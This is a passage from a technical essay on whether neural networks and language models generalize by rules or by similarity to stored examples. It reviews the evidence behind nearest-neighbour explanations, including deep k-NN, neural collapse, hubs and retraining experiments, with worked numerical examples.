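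A learner with no preference between the two features would have scored about 50%. The network scored lower because it learned the word far more easily than the sentiment, as its cue-conflict accuracy of 19.7% shows. Feature-level bias could therefore account for much of the 0.54.

The experiments on photographs of faces deal with this problem better. Dasgupta and colleagues trained image networks of many sizes on six pairs of attributes, such as "wearing lipstick" and "mouth open". The score varied with feature-level bias, but their fitted line still gave a positive score at zero bias, and network size made no difference.

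The effect also mattered in practice because the data set contains few blond men. One network, trained to classify faces as male or not, was correct for about 60% of blond men. This rose to about 75% after the researchers removed all the blond women from the training data, even though those images were correctly labelled.

Partial exposure also makes colour and shape correlate in the training data, and a network might be following that correlation. Dasgupta and colleagues built other training sets with the same correlation and found that accuracy fell much less. This control is weaker than it looks, because those sets included some examples of the combination that the test holds out. These examples made up an eighth of the training data in the face experiment, and they would have helped an exemplar learner too.

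### Examples in the weights and examples in the prompt

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the partial-exposure test to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer can use information stored in its weights during training or examples in the prompt, the text it receives as input.

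Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial items made of two strings of numbers, one for each feature. In one experiment, each kind of item kept the same label throughout training, so the transformer had to store the labels in its weights. Its answers on the held-out combination followed the rule completely. In another, the labels changed with every training sequence, so the transformer learned to look for them in the prompt. When the partial-exposure items were then put in the prompt, the transformer gave the two labels equally often, as an exemplar learner would.

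A language model with 70 billion parameters, by contrast, partly followed a rule. Chan and colleagues gave it colour and shape words as items and nonsense words as labels. To allow for any bias toward colour or shape, they compared how often the model classified by the defining feature with how often it did so in a cue-conflict control. It used the defining feature more often than in the control, whether that feature was colour or shape. The difference was smaller for a model with 7 billion parameters and almost absent for one with 1 billion.

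Making the small transformers bigger did not make them generalize by rule from a prompt, but training them on sequences that required the rule did. Chan and colleagues suggest that language has enough rule-like structure to teach this behavior, and that only larger models learn it.

The small transformers and the networks in the film and face experiments all relied only on their weights, but the transformers generalized in a rule-like way and the other networks in an exemplar-like way. The experiments differ in both architecture and data, so it is hard to say which caused the difference. Neither kind of generalization seems inherent to neural networks.

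The prompt result is also a poor argument for explaining a decision by training examples. A transformer can compare a new item directly with the items in a prompt because they are part of its input, but it can't do this with its training set.

Not all later models generalize by similarity to the examples in their prompts. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used the number game, in which a player sees a few numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and judges which others belong with them. They fitted a statistical model with one parameter for the preference for mathematical rules over ranges of nearby numbers. The best-fitting value was 0.9 for people and 1, the maximum, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The statistical model fitted o1-mini's answers much less well than people's, so the value of 1 is not very informative by itself. But o1-mini also showed little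 of people's tendency to accept numbers close to the examples, and when given a single number, it rarely accepted any other. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model showed no rich pattern of generalization by either rule or similarity.

All of these models are now old, and their results are mainly of historical interest. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, 2025) reports tests of 13 newer language models on rules stated in words. Some cases were hard because the rule's wording and its purpose supported opposite answers. The models' judgements stayed close to people's even on cases written after the training data ended, so recall of the same cases is unlikely to explain the similarity. However, applying a stated rule is easier than finding one from examples.

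### Invented adjectives

In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024), Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues make the most direct claim that a language model generalizes from stored examples. They studied how GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, turns adjectives into nouns. English has two common endings for this, -ity as in "availability" and -ness as in "selfishness". Adjectives in -able nearly always take -ity and those in -ish take -ness, but adjectives in -ive and -ous vary.

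Hofmann and colleagues chose GPT-J because its training text is public. They generated 50 invented adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", for each of the four classes and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in that text. For each adjective, they recorded which noun GPT-J gave the higher probability, using 12 prompts.

They then trained two simpler models on the real adjectives and nouns in the same text. The rule model merges word pairs into increasingly general rules and applies the most reliable one that fits. The exemplar model is the generalized context model, with the two endings as its categories. Each model has a "type" version, which counts every word once, and a "token" version, which counts every occurrence. The table shows how often each agreed with GPT-J.

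| Adjective ending | Rule model, types | Rule model, tokens | Exemplar model, types | Exemplar model, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| -ish | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| -ive | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.622 | 0.688 |
| -ous | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

The models match GPT-J equally well on the regular classes because they all make the same predictions there. The token-based exemplar model matches GPT-J's predictions for -ous significantly more often than any other model does. For -ive, its lead over the token-based rule model (0.688 to 0.662) is not significant.

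The rule model and the token-based exemplar model predict different nouns for the invented adjective "pepulative". The rule model predicts "pepulativity" because its rule is that adjectives in -tive take -ity. Among real adjectives in -lative, too, nouns in -ity outnumber those in -ness by 88 to 27. But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so the token-based exemplar model predicts "pepulativeness", which was also GPT-J's choice.

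This is decent evidence that GPT-J's choices depend on particular frequent words, but it less clearly favors exemplars over rules. The type-based exemplar model came last on both variable classes, so the advantage comes from exemplars and token counts together. Even the best model disagreed with GPT-J about 30% of the time. The comparison also included only one rule model, and Barsalou argued that a rich enough abstraction can match any exemplar model.

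### What word frequency adds

GPT-J might still use a rule for the regular classes and analogy for the rest. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues used real adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the training text. They measured GPT-J's confidence as the gap between the log probabilities of the noun that occurs and the noun that doesn't. They reasoned that if GPT-J formed regular nouns by rule, its confidence should not depend on how often a particular noun occurred in the training text.

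GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occurred more than 100 times than about nouns that occurred at most ten times. This held for all ten endings tested and with every prompt, though the effect was smallest for the most regular endings. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J handles none of these classes by rule and stores the individual nouns in its weights.

The first half of that conclusion goes further than the evidence. A language model learns to give higher probability to text it has seen more often, so it should favour familiar nouns even if it also has a rule for unfamiliar ones. The frequency effect is evidence against a model that uses only a rule and stores nothing about individual words. It doesn't show how GPT-J forms words it has never seen, such as "friquishness", and the rule and exemplar models tied on those words.

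Showing that a network stores its training words also doesn't show that it compares new words with them. Weights that preserve facts about "manipulativeness" could influence the answer for "pepulative" without the network retrieving the first word and comparing it with the second.

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 English speakers to choose between the nouns. The type-based exemplar model matched their choices best, which suggests that each word counts once when people generalize, whereas every occurrence of a word counts for GPT-J. GPT-4 matched people's choices even less often than GPT-J did on the variable classes (44% against 63% for -ive, and 40% against 50% for -ous). GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score may not carry over to current models.

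Inferring from a network's behaviour that it stores abstractions is no safer than inferring that it stores cases. *Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) re-examined Jian and Manning's finding that GPT-2 began to distinguish classes of verbs, such as verbs of giving and verbs of motion, about 50 training steps before it distinguished verbs within a class. Jian and Manning took this as a sign that GPT-2 learned abstractions first.

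Houghton and Kapatsinski simulated learners that treat every verb separately and have no representation of classes. One of them, which moves smoothly from ignorance towards each verb's true pattern of use, still seemed to learn classes before individual verbs in 85% of 5,400 runs. This happened because the test for classes requires only that verbs differ more between classes than within them, however small the differences, while the test for individual verbs requires differences of a fixed size. A second learner could produce either order, depending on how strongly it reacted to single observations.

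### New verbs and new formats

Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, tested the rule for turning active sentences into passive ones. Most English speakers can easily apply it to a sentence saying that something "blorked" something else, without knowing what blorking is. In training, people and models saw the made-up verb only in active sentences and learned which nouns could be its subject and which its object. Wilson and Frank then tested whether the people and models put the same nouns in the right places in passive sentences.

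The nouns used with "blork" affected how easily it could be treated as a version of a known verb. In the first experiment, its subjects were white things and its objects red things, which fits no English verb. In the second, the subjects were buildings and the objects vehicles, which fits a few uncommon verbs such as "house". In both, the 40 people whose data Wilson and Frank analysed were about as accurate on passives as on actives. All the language models were less accurate on passives.

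The third experiment used people as subjects and drinks as objects, as with "sip" and "gulp". Some models now succeeded, with BERT doing as well on passives as on actives and a Llama model doing better on passives. GPT-2 and two others still did worse on passives. Wilson and Frank conclude that the models extend a new verb to the passive by analogy with verbs of similar meaning.

The contrast with people is clear, but the models had under 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The analogy also depends on a model's representation of a word, which summarizes how that word is used across a large amount of text, so a particular sentence about sipping tea probably doesn't explain a model's answer about "blorked".

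*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) defends language models that fail tests of this kind, arguing that people often depart from rules too, so a failure may be humanlike. That is a fair objection to many tests, but it doesn't apply to this one because people passed it.

Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, changed the format of problems while keeping the procedure for solving them the same. The task was to find the shortest time for a job, such as cooking a dish, when some steps can run in parallel. Each problem was presented in ordinary language, as a graph and as computer code. A model that learned the procedure independently of its format should be able to apply it in all three, but training on graphs or code alone did not reliably help with the problems in ordinary language.

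Accuracy depended heavily on the order of training. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 78% of the ordinary-language problems after training on graphs and then on language, 70% after the same amount of training on language alone, and 43% after training on language and then on graphs.

Lin and colleagues then tested whether the number of similar problems the model had learned to solve, or how similar the closest of these were, better predicted success on a test problem. They measured similarity on the underlying graph of steps, whatever the format. Closeness predicted success slightly better. In the model trained on graphs and then language, its correlation with success was 0.265, against 0.245 for the number of similar problems. They interpret this as generalization by analogy.

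The support is weak, because a correlation of 0.265 accounts for about 7% of the variation and each figure is the best of several tried. Both candidates are also forms of similarity, so the comparison doesn't test similarity against a rule.

### Where the nearest cases are missing or wrong

In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 on addition after removing similar sums from its training data. They trained it on sums of two numbers below 100, leaving out a square block of 441 sums around 50 + 50. GPT-2 failed in the middle of the block and succeeded near the edges. It had answered every test sum correctly when the data was split at random, and leaving out a smaller block, ten numbers across, caused no failures.

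Hu and colleagues call this case-based reasoning, by which they mean that accuracy depends on having had similar cases in training, not that the model retrieves cases from a store. The results also show that "similar" need not mean numerically close. When GPT-2 learned to write out its working digit by digit, it could solve 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, although both lay inside the block. The second sum requires the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, which had never occurred in training. Many numerically distant sums could have supplied other steps like it.

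Training could also change this dependence. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to quote and follow explicit rules for addition, using 100 examples of up to five digits, and it then got more than 95% of 12-digit sums right.

In a stricter test, the nearest cases all have the wrong label. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, used rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of the three cells centred on it are 1, and 0 otherwise. Gray withheld the answer for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns.

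Suppose the missing pattern is 111, for which the right answer is 1. Its nearest neighbours, 110, 101 and 011, all have the answer 0. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.4, the exemplar model's total similarity is 1.26 for 0 and 0.48 for 1, so it gives the right answer a probability of only 0.28. Gray proves that nearest-neighbour classifiers and a wide range of other similarity-based methods must get the missing pattern wrong.

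A small transformer could predict the missing pattern correctly. It succeeded in 8 of 80 short training runs, and in 47 of 60 longer runs on patterns it had failed on at first. The transformer had indirect evidence because it learned to predict several rows ahead, and a wrong guess for the missing pattern caused errors in later rows, where training corrected it. On a related rule, transformers that predicted only one row ahead never succeeded. But a similarity-based method would need more than this evidence, since decision trees with the same inputs and the same later rows got less than 1% of the missing cases right.

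This result proves that transformers can generalize by something other than the similarity of inputs, but it doesn't show how often large language models do so.

Gray also ran a nearest-neighbour classifier on the raw patterns and on the representations inside the successful transformers. It was never right about the missing case on the raw patterns, but it was right between 72% and 100% of the time on the final representations of a cell and its two neighbours. The training examples with the correct label became nearest neighbours of the input only after the transformer had computed whether the number of 1s was odd. Someone who searched the final representations for similar training examples would mostly find these, and might mistake them for the reason behind the answer.

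## Finding neighbours in a network's internal layers

In Gray's transformers, the nearest neighbours of the raw patterns differed from those of the final representations, so anyone who explains an output by its neighbours has to decide where to look for them. Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel avoid this choice in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* by searching every layer. Their method replaces the network's own prediction with one based on the neighbours' labels, and uses the same labels to calculate two measures of how well the training data supports it.

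### Deep k-nearest neighbours step by step

The method needs a trained network and a calibration set, a few hundred labelled examples that played no part in training. For a new input, it works as follows:

1. Run the input through the network and record its representation at each layer.
2. At each layer, find the k training examples whose representations are closest by cosine distance, and note their labels.
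3. For each candidate label, count the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. This count is the candidate's nonconformity.
4. Compute the same count for every calibration example, using its true label.
5. Give each candidate a p-value, the share of calibration examples whose count is at least as high as the candidate's.
6. Predict the candidate with the highest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility, and its confidence is 1 minus the second-highest p-value.

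Suppose a network with three layers reads a handwritten digit, and k = 5.

| Layer | Neighbours' labels, closest first | Labels other than 4 | Labels other than 9 | Labels other than 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 4, 7, 4, 9 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4, 9, 4, 4, 9 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 9, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | | 6 | 10 | 14 |

Suppose also that the calibration set has 20 digits, of which 16 have counts of 5 or less and the other four have counts of 6, 8, 10 and 12. Four of the 20 counts are at least 6, so the p-value of "4" is 0.2. Two are at least 10, so the p-value of "9" is 0.1. All other labels have a p-value of 0. The prediction is "4", with a credibility of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.9.

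The confidence is high because no other label has much support. The credibility is low because "4" has little support too. Only a fifth of the calibration digits had as little support for their true labels. Neither figure is the probability that "4" is correct.

The calibration set affects only these two figures. A lower count never gets a lower p-value, so apart from ties the prediction is the most common label among all the neighbours. In this example that label is "4", which nine of the 15 neighbours have.

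Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75 and found that the vote was about as accurate as the original network. The vote scored 99.1% on handwritten digits (the network scored 99.2%), 90.9% on photographed house numbers (90.6%) and 93.6% on traffic signs (93.4%).

As with Su and colleagues' wrapper boxes, the neighbours explain the result of the vote, not how the original network reached its decision. The only claim they support about the network is that its decision agrees with the vote.

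### Unfamiliar inputs and faulty data

A classifying network usually converts its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. These probabilities can be high even for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Papernot and McDaniel tested their digit network on pictures of letters and on digits rotated by 45 degrees. Credibility averaged 6% for the letters and the softmax probability 33%, while the averages for the rotated digits were 9% and 31%. When they gave the house-number network photographs of animals and vehicles, credibility averaged 15% and the softmax probability 52%.

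These figures are not quite comparable, because credibility also varies widely for ordinary inputs, while their softmax probabilities are nearly always above 80%. But an average credibility this low is a useful warning that the training data has little bearing on the inputs.

The neighbours also helped to find errors in the data, a use that needs only the agreement claim. Papernot and McDaniel searched the test sets for images where the vote gave high credibility to a label other than the recorded one. Some of the digits and house numbers they found were mislabelled, such as a 4 recorded as a 9, and others were ambiguous. They found no mislabelled traffic signs.

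Another case pointed to a possible flaw in the training data. A widely used image network had classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten training images nearest to the photograph at the last hidden layer. Seven showed black basketball players and three showed white ones, often with a ball in the air near the top of the picture. Earlier researchers had blamed the error on skin colour, but the neighbours suggested that the ball might matter too. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the ball out, the network classified the photograph as "racket", and the new neighbours showed white tennis players, mostly on grass.

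The cropping is the evidence, because changing the input changed the output. The neighbours only suggested what to crop. They were almost certain to show basketball, since the search covered only training images with the predicted label. They also shared other features with the photograph, including white clothing and the position of the arms, and we can't tell from the neighbours alone which of these the network used. Papernot and McDaniel accept that skin colour may still have contributed.

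### Neighbours and the importance of words

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) applied the method to text in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*. On six classification tasks, its accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of that of the original networks.

Wallace and colleagues then used the neighbours to work out which words mattered. The usual method is to delete each word in turn and measure how far the network's probability for its answer falls. They instead measured the fall in conformity, the share of neighbours that have the predicted label. In film reviews averaging 20 words, their method highlighted 3.65 words per review, compared with 5.79 for the usual method.

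The word "terribly" also ranked as less negative by conformity than by the usual method. Wallace and colleagues wrote 66 positive reviews containing phrases such as "terribly impressive" and ranked the words in each from most negative to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.68 by the usual method, close to the most negative possible, and 7.9 by conformity.

Wallace and colleagues count this as an improvement, because people don't read "terribly" as negative in such phrases. But deleting the word did shift the original network's probability, so an explanation that gives the word little weight is more plausible and less faithful to that network. It may still be faithful to the nearest-neighbour version, because deleting the word hardly changed that version's vote.

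Their results on a known flaw in a dataset are more convincing. The task was to decide whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The people who wrote the sentences had habits that gave the answer away, such as using "nobody" in contradictions. Conformity ranked "nobody" as the most important word every time it appeared in a contradiction, which suggests that the network had learned this shortcut.

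### Networks that give the same answers as k-NN

Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018) make the best case for the process claim in *DNN or k-NN*. They trained three image networks of different depths on handwritten digits and on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At intervals during training, they ran k-NN with k = 30 on the last representation and counted how often its label for a test image matched the network's. The match rate rose during training and was higher for deeper networks, approaching 100% for the deepest.

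Cohen and colleagues also trained the deepest network on random labels, which it could memorize but not generalize from. This time they compared the probabilities that k-NN and the network gave to each label. With true labels, the gap between these probabilities had changed in much the same way on training and test images as training went on. With random labels, the gap shrank almost to zero on the training images once the network had memorized them, but grew on the test images. The gaps diverged in a similar way with true labels when they made the network overfit by giving it less data and removing the usual safeguards against overfitting.

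The match no longer held when the network stopped generalizing, which is stronger evidence than a high match rate alone. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a network that generalizes learns a new space for its inputs and classifies them by nearest-neighbour search in that space.

However, logistic regression and a support vector machine (the maximum-margin classifier from the six-point example) also matched the network when applied to the same representations. Both are linear classifiers, and neither looks up training examples to make a prediction. Their success is expected, because the last layer of such a network also computes a linear rule, in the same form as logistic regression. After the network had memorized random labels, they tracked it better than k-NN did, although they too diverged from it in some runs. A linear rule therefore describes the network's answers in more conditions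 than k-NN does.

High match rates also result partly from accuracy. Two classifiers that are each right on 95% of test images must give the same answer on at least 90% of them, however they work. This matters less for CIFAR-100, where networks make more mistakes and a match rate near 100% means that k-NN makes mostly the same mistakes. But even shared mistakes could come from the representation, which k-NN and the last layer both take as input.

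Gu and Tresp (2019) raise a different objection in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*. They found that networks trained on the same random labels from different random initialisations learned very different functions, whereas k-NN always gives the same classifier for the same data. This is evidence against the idea that a network behaves like k-NN on the raw images. It doesn't refute Cohen and colleagues, who ran k-NN on the network's own representations, because networks with different representations would also give different neighbours.

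None of these comparisons shows whether the neighbours affected the output, which Yadav and Chaudhuri tested by retraining.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found a pattern that helps to explain why such different classifiers agree. They trained three kinds of image network on seven datasets and carried on long after the networks had almost stopped making errors on the training data. Four changes, which they call neural collapse, took place in the last layer:

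- The representations of each class's training examples shrank towards the class average.
- The class averages moved to equal distances from the overall average and from one another.
- The last layer's weights for each class lined up with that class's average.
- The network's answer became the class with the nearest average.

The fourth change follows from the others. Measure everything from the overall average, and let h be the input's representation and m_c the average of class c. Then:

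|h − m_c|² = |h|² − 2(h · m_c) + |m_c|²

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and the last term is too, because the class averages are equally long. The nearest average is therefore the one with the largest dot product h · m_c. When the weights for each class are proportional to m_c, the network's score is this dot product multiplied by a positive constant, plus a term that is the same for every class. The class with the highest score is then always the class with the nearest average. The share of test images for which these two classes differed fell towards zero as training continued.

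Nearest neighbours give the same answer for a similar reason. If each class's training examples lie almost at one point, the class with the nearest example is nearly always the class with the nearest average. An exemplar model, a prototype model and a linear rule then all reproduce the network's labels, so it is impossible to tell from the labels which of them describes the process. This is Barsalou's problem again, except that the network's last step is known to be the linear rule.

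Collapse also makes the choice of neighbour fragile. Suppose class A has three training examples at (1.00, 0.01), (1.01, 0.00) and (0.99, −0.01), and class B has collapsed to (−1, 0). A new input at (0.6, 0.3) lies at distances of 0.494, 0.508 and 0.498 from the three A examples and 1.63 from B. The input clearly belongs to A, but its nearest example is only 0.004 closer than the next. At (0.6, 0.1), the input would still belong to A, but the third example would be the nearest.

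New inputs do tend to lie outside the clusters. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that collapse often happens on the training examples but not on test examples, which stay spread out. This is compatible with Papyan and colleagues' result for test images, which concerns only which class average is nearest.

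The choice among neighbours of the same class is not completely arbitrary, though. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five, so that airplanes and dogs, for instance, shared a label. They trained a network on the five labels until it collapsed its representations into one cluster per label. Within each cluster, the two original classes still formed separate groups. Yang and colleagues clustered the representations without using the original labels, trained a linear classifier on the resulting groups, and recovered the ten classes with 93% accuracy on test images.

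The nearest neighbours of a dog in this network would therefore probably be dogs that really do resemble it. But the network was trained only to tell dogs from airplanes, and the small differences between one dog and another have little effect on its output. Showing similar dogs would suggest a finer decision than the network was trained to make.

### How far collapse holds for current models

Most of the evidence for collapse comes from image classifiers that went through their training data hundreds of times, and shorter training may not produce it. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked within-class variation in an image network on two sets of photographs and in a language network, BERT, on two text tasks. It found no strong evidence of collapse in any of the four cases within the standard number of training steps.

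The training algorithm also affects whether neural collapse emerges. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, carried out about 3,900 training runs on small image networks. Ordinary gradient descent and its popular variant Adam led towards collapse, but AdamW, which is widely used for transformers, did not. Adam and AdamW differ in how they apply weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. Adam adds this pull to the gradient before scaling each parameter's step, while AdamW applies it separately.

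This result weakens the argument about neighbours less than it might seem to, because neighbours become interchangeable when each class shrinks, and AdamW produced much of that shrinkage. In one comparison, the measure of within-class variation fell by 97.2% with AdamW and 99.5% with Adam. AdamW fell further short on the symmetrical arrangement of the averages and weights. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) also reports that a small vision transformer trained with AdamW on handwritten digits met a relaxed standard for within-class shrinkage after about 400 passes through the data, but did not meet the stricter standard within 800.

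*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists the conditions associated with collapse, including labels without noise and training beyond the point of zero error. Language models trained on ordinary text meet neither of these, because they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the same text can continue in many ways. Hui and colleagues add that models trained on huge text collections often see each item less than once on average, and that networks trained this way do not collapse on their training data.

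Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured the effect in 14 language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. He grouped positions in a text by the token that came next and divided the variation in the models' late representations into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share in 13 models | Share in the exception, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Different contexts with the same next token | 79–91% | 69% |
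| Different tokens within a broad category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Different broad categories | 4–12% | 28% |

The first share would be close to zero if the models had collapsed. It showed no consistent trend with size. Abrahao argues that the variation stores information about the context, and proves, for a binary case, that representations cannot collapse when the choice of token within a category depends on context.

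These models are small by current standards, but text is just as ambiguous for larger models, so those probably do not collapse either. The neighbours of a language model's representation are therefore not interchangeable the way a collapsed classifier's are. Without collapse, they also may not agree with the model's output, so anyone who shows them as an explanation has to check whether they do.

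### The choice of layer, distance and k

Cohen and colleagues ran k-NN on each layer of their deepest network and found that k-NN's accuracy improved gradually from the first layers to the last. Papernot and McDaniel likewise found fewer different labels among an input's 75 nearest neighbours at later layers. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) ran k-NN on a network's representations and could explain predictions with a few training examples without losing accuracy. However, the choice of layer could affect accuracy a lot.

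A late layer is the natural choice for someone who wants neighbours that agree with the network's output. But agreement is also less informative there, because late representations already contain most of the network's decision. In the extreme case, if someone compared inputs by the network's final label alone, the neighbours would be all the training examples the network gave the same label, and they would explain nothing about how it chose that label.

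The number of neighbours, k, can also matter. In the digit example, four of the five neighbours at the third layer are 4s, but the closest is a 9. With k = 1, a user would see a 9 as the explanation for an answer of "4". Wallace and colleagues report that their results hardly depended on k, but they also used 75 neighbours at each layer. Few people would look through that many, but showing only the first few leaves out most of the votes that decided the label.

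*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) applied three basic tests to a range of similarity measures. One test checks whether the examples a measure selects belong to the same class as the input, and another checks whether they belong to the same subclass. Some measures did so poorly that the paper advises against using them. The cosine similarity of gradients, which compares the directions in which two examples push the network's parameters, did best. The class and subclass tests are a sensible minimum, but they favour examples that agree with the input's class, so passing them is not evidence that the network compared the input with those examples.

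### Hubs

Some training examples turn up as neighbours of a great many inputs. These examples are called hubs, and they are common when representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain them with data scattered around a centre according to the normal distribution. In many dimensions, the directions from the centre to any two points x and y are nearly at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem gives approximately:

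|x − y|² ≈ |x|² + |y|²

Suppose an input has a squared distance of 1,000 from the centre, and two training examples have squared distances of 950 and 1,050. The examples' squared distances from the input are then about 1,950 and 2,050. The first example is nearer, and it would also be nearer to almost any other input, just because it is closer to the centre.

*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes hubs as a general consequence of high-dimensional geometry, whatever the distribution of the data. Salvy and colleagues give a counterexample in which points spread evenly over a sphere produce no hubs in any number of dimensions, because no point is more central than the rest. They attribute hubs to uneven density, which draws neighbours from the more crowded regions. Real data is rarely spread evenly, so the disagreement matters little in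 practice.

Salvy and colleagues looked for hubs in the representations of several well-known networks by finding the five nearest neighbours of every item in a dataset. The table gives their results for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Network | Dimensions | How often the top 1% of images appeared, relative to the average | Images that never appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 12.6 times | 20% |
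| Inception-v3 | 2,048 | 5.7 times | 20% |
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | 4.4 times | 10% |
| DINOv3 | 4,096 | 8.0 times | 20% |

Without hubs, the top 1% of images would appear a little over twice as often as the average, and fewer than 1% would never appear. DINOv3, the newest of the four networks, has more pronounced hubs than its predecessor, so the problem is not confined to old networks. The worst result was for VGG16 on photographs of bedrooms, where 31% of images were never among another image's neighbours.

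A person who checked many of a network's decisions by their nearest examples would therefore see some images repeatedly and others never. The images that never appear may still have affected the network, because it was trained on all of them. But hubs can be relevant. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) found that the hubs among a language model's predictions were mostly common tokens that suited the context and were often reasonable guesses.

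Rescaling the distances can remove hubs. The method that worked best for Salvy and colleagues repeatedly adjusts the distances until the average distance from an item to its neighbours is the same for every item. Across 17 combinations of network and dataset, it cut the relative frequency of the top 1% from 8.8 to 1.7 and the share of items that never appeared from 20% to almost zero. Projecting the representations onto a sphere, which ranks neighbours by cosine distance, reduced the figures only to 6.0 and 12%.

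These corrections change which examples count as nearest without changing the network or its output.

Small changes to an input can alter its neighbours too. Sometimes the output also changes, but in a collapsed class even a slight shift may reorder the neighbours without changing the output.

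## Removing the neighbours and retraining the network

Yadav and Chaudhuri tested the causal claim directly by deleting an input's neighbours and training new networks.

They first checked which layer's neighbours agreed best with the network, using 1,000 handwritten digits and 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. At the last layer, the label of the single nearest training image matched the network's answer for 99.8% of the digits and 88.1% of the photographs. At the first layer, the figures were 96.2% and 32.8%. High agreement is evidently easy to reach on the digits, since very little of the processing needed to recognize them has happened by the first layer.

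They then took 500 test images from each dataset. For each image, they deleted its k nearest neighbours at the last layer, trained a new network from scratch and compared its answer with the original network's. They also recorded the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

| Neighbours deleted | Digits with a new label | Photographs with a new label | Photographs with no fall in loss |
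|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 21.2% | 30.2% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 23.2% | 30.6% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 23.4% | 32.8% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 19.5% | 30.3% |

Deleting up to 20 neighbours left at least 99% of the digits' labels unchanged, so if "the output" means the label, the causal claim is false for nearly all the digits.

The results for the photographs are harder to interpret. Deleting one image out of 50,000 seems to have changed a fifth of the labels, but deleting 20 didn't change any more than that. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining images contain enough information to make up for the missing ones. That could explain why extra deletions made no difference, but not why deleting one image changed so many labels. The paper gives no figures for retraining with nothing deleted, so it is unclear how many labels would have changed anyway.

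Two of the paper's other results suggest that most of these labels would have changed anyway. Deleting helpful examples should raise the loss, but the loss fell for about 70% of the photographs. Yadav and Chaudhuri also tried deleting images chosen by influence functions, which estimate the effect of retraining, and again 19% to 23% of the labels changed. The rate was about the same regardless of which images they deleted or how many. They searched only 1,000 training images for influential ones, so this is not a fair test of influence functions.

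### Retraining with nothing deleted

Training involves several random choices, including the initial parameters and the order of the batches. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, measured how much these matter by training the same kind of network five times on unchanged CIFAR-10 data. Any two of the networks disagreed on about 8% of the test images. Networks given the same initial parameters and batch order still disagreed on 3.7% when trained on graphics processors, whose arithmetic is not exactly repeatable, but on none when trained on ordinary processors.

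Controlling only some of the randomness in training may not help much. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that each source alone made CIFAR-10 networks vary about as much as several sources together.

Subtracting 8% from Yadav and Chaudhuri's 19% to 23% would not isolate the effect of the missing neighbours, because the two experiments used different networks. Accuracy also limits how often two networks can disagree. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' networks were each wrong on about 8.3% of test images, so any two could disagree on at most about 17%. Yadav and Chaudhuri's figures are higher than that, so their networks must have made more errors, and less accurate networks can disagree more often by chance.

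### One example against the noise

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) included the missing comparison. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, then retrained them without each training image in turn. They saved five versions of the network from each of ten runs, both with and without the image, which gave them 50 networks of each kind. For every pair of a training image and a test image, they then calculated a p-value, the probability of a change in loss at least as large as the one observed if deleting the training image had no effect.

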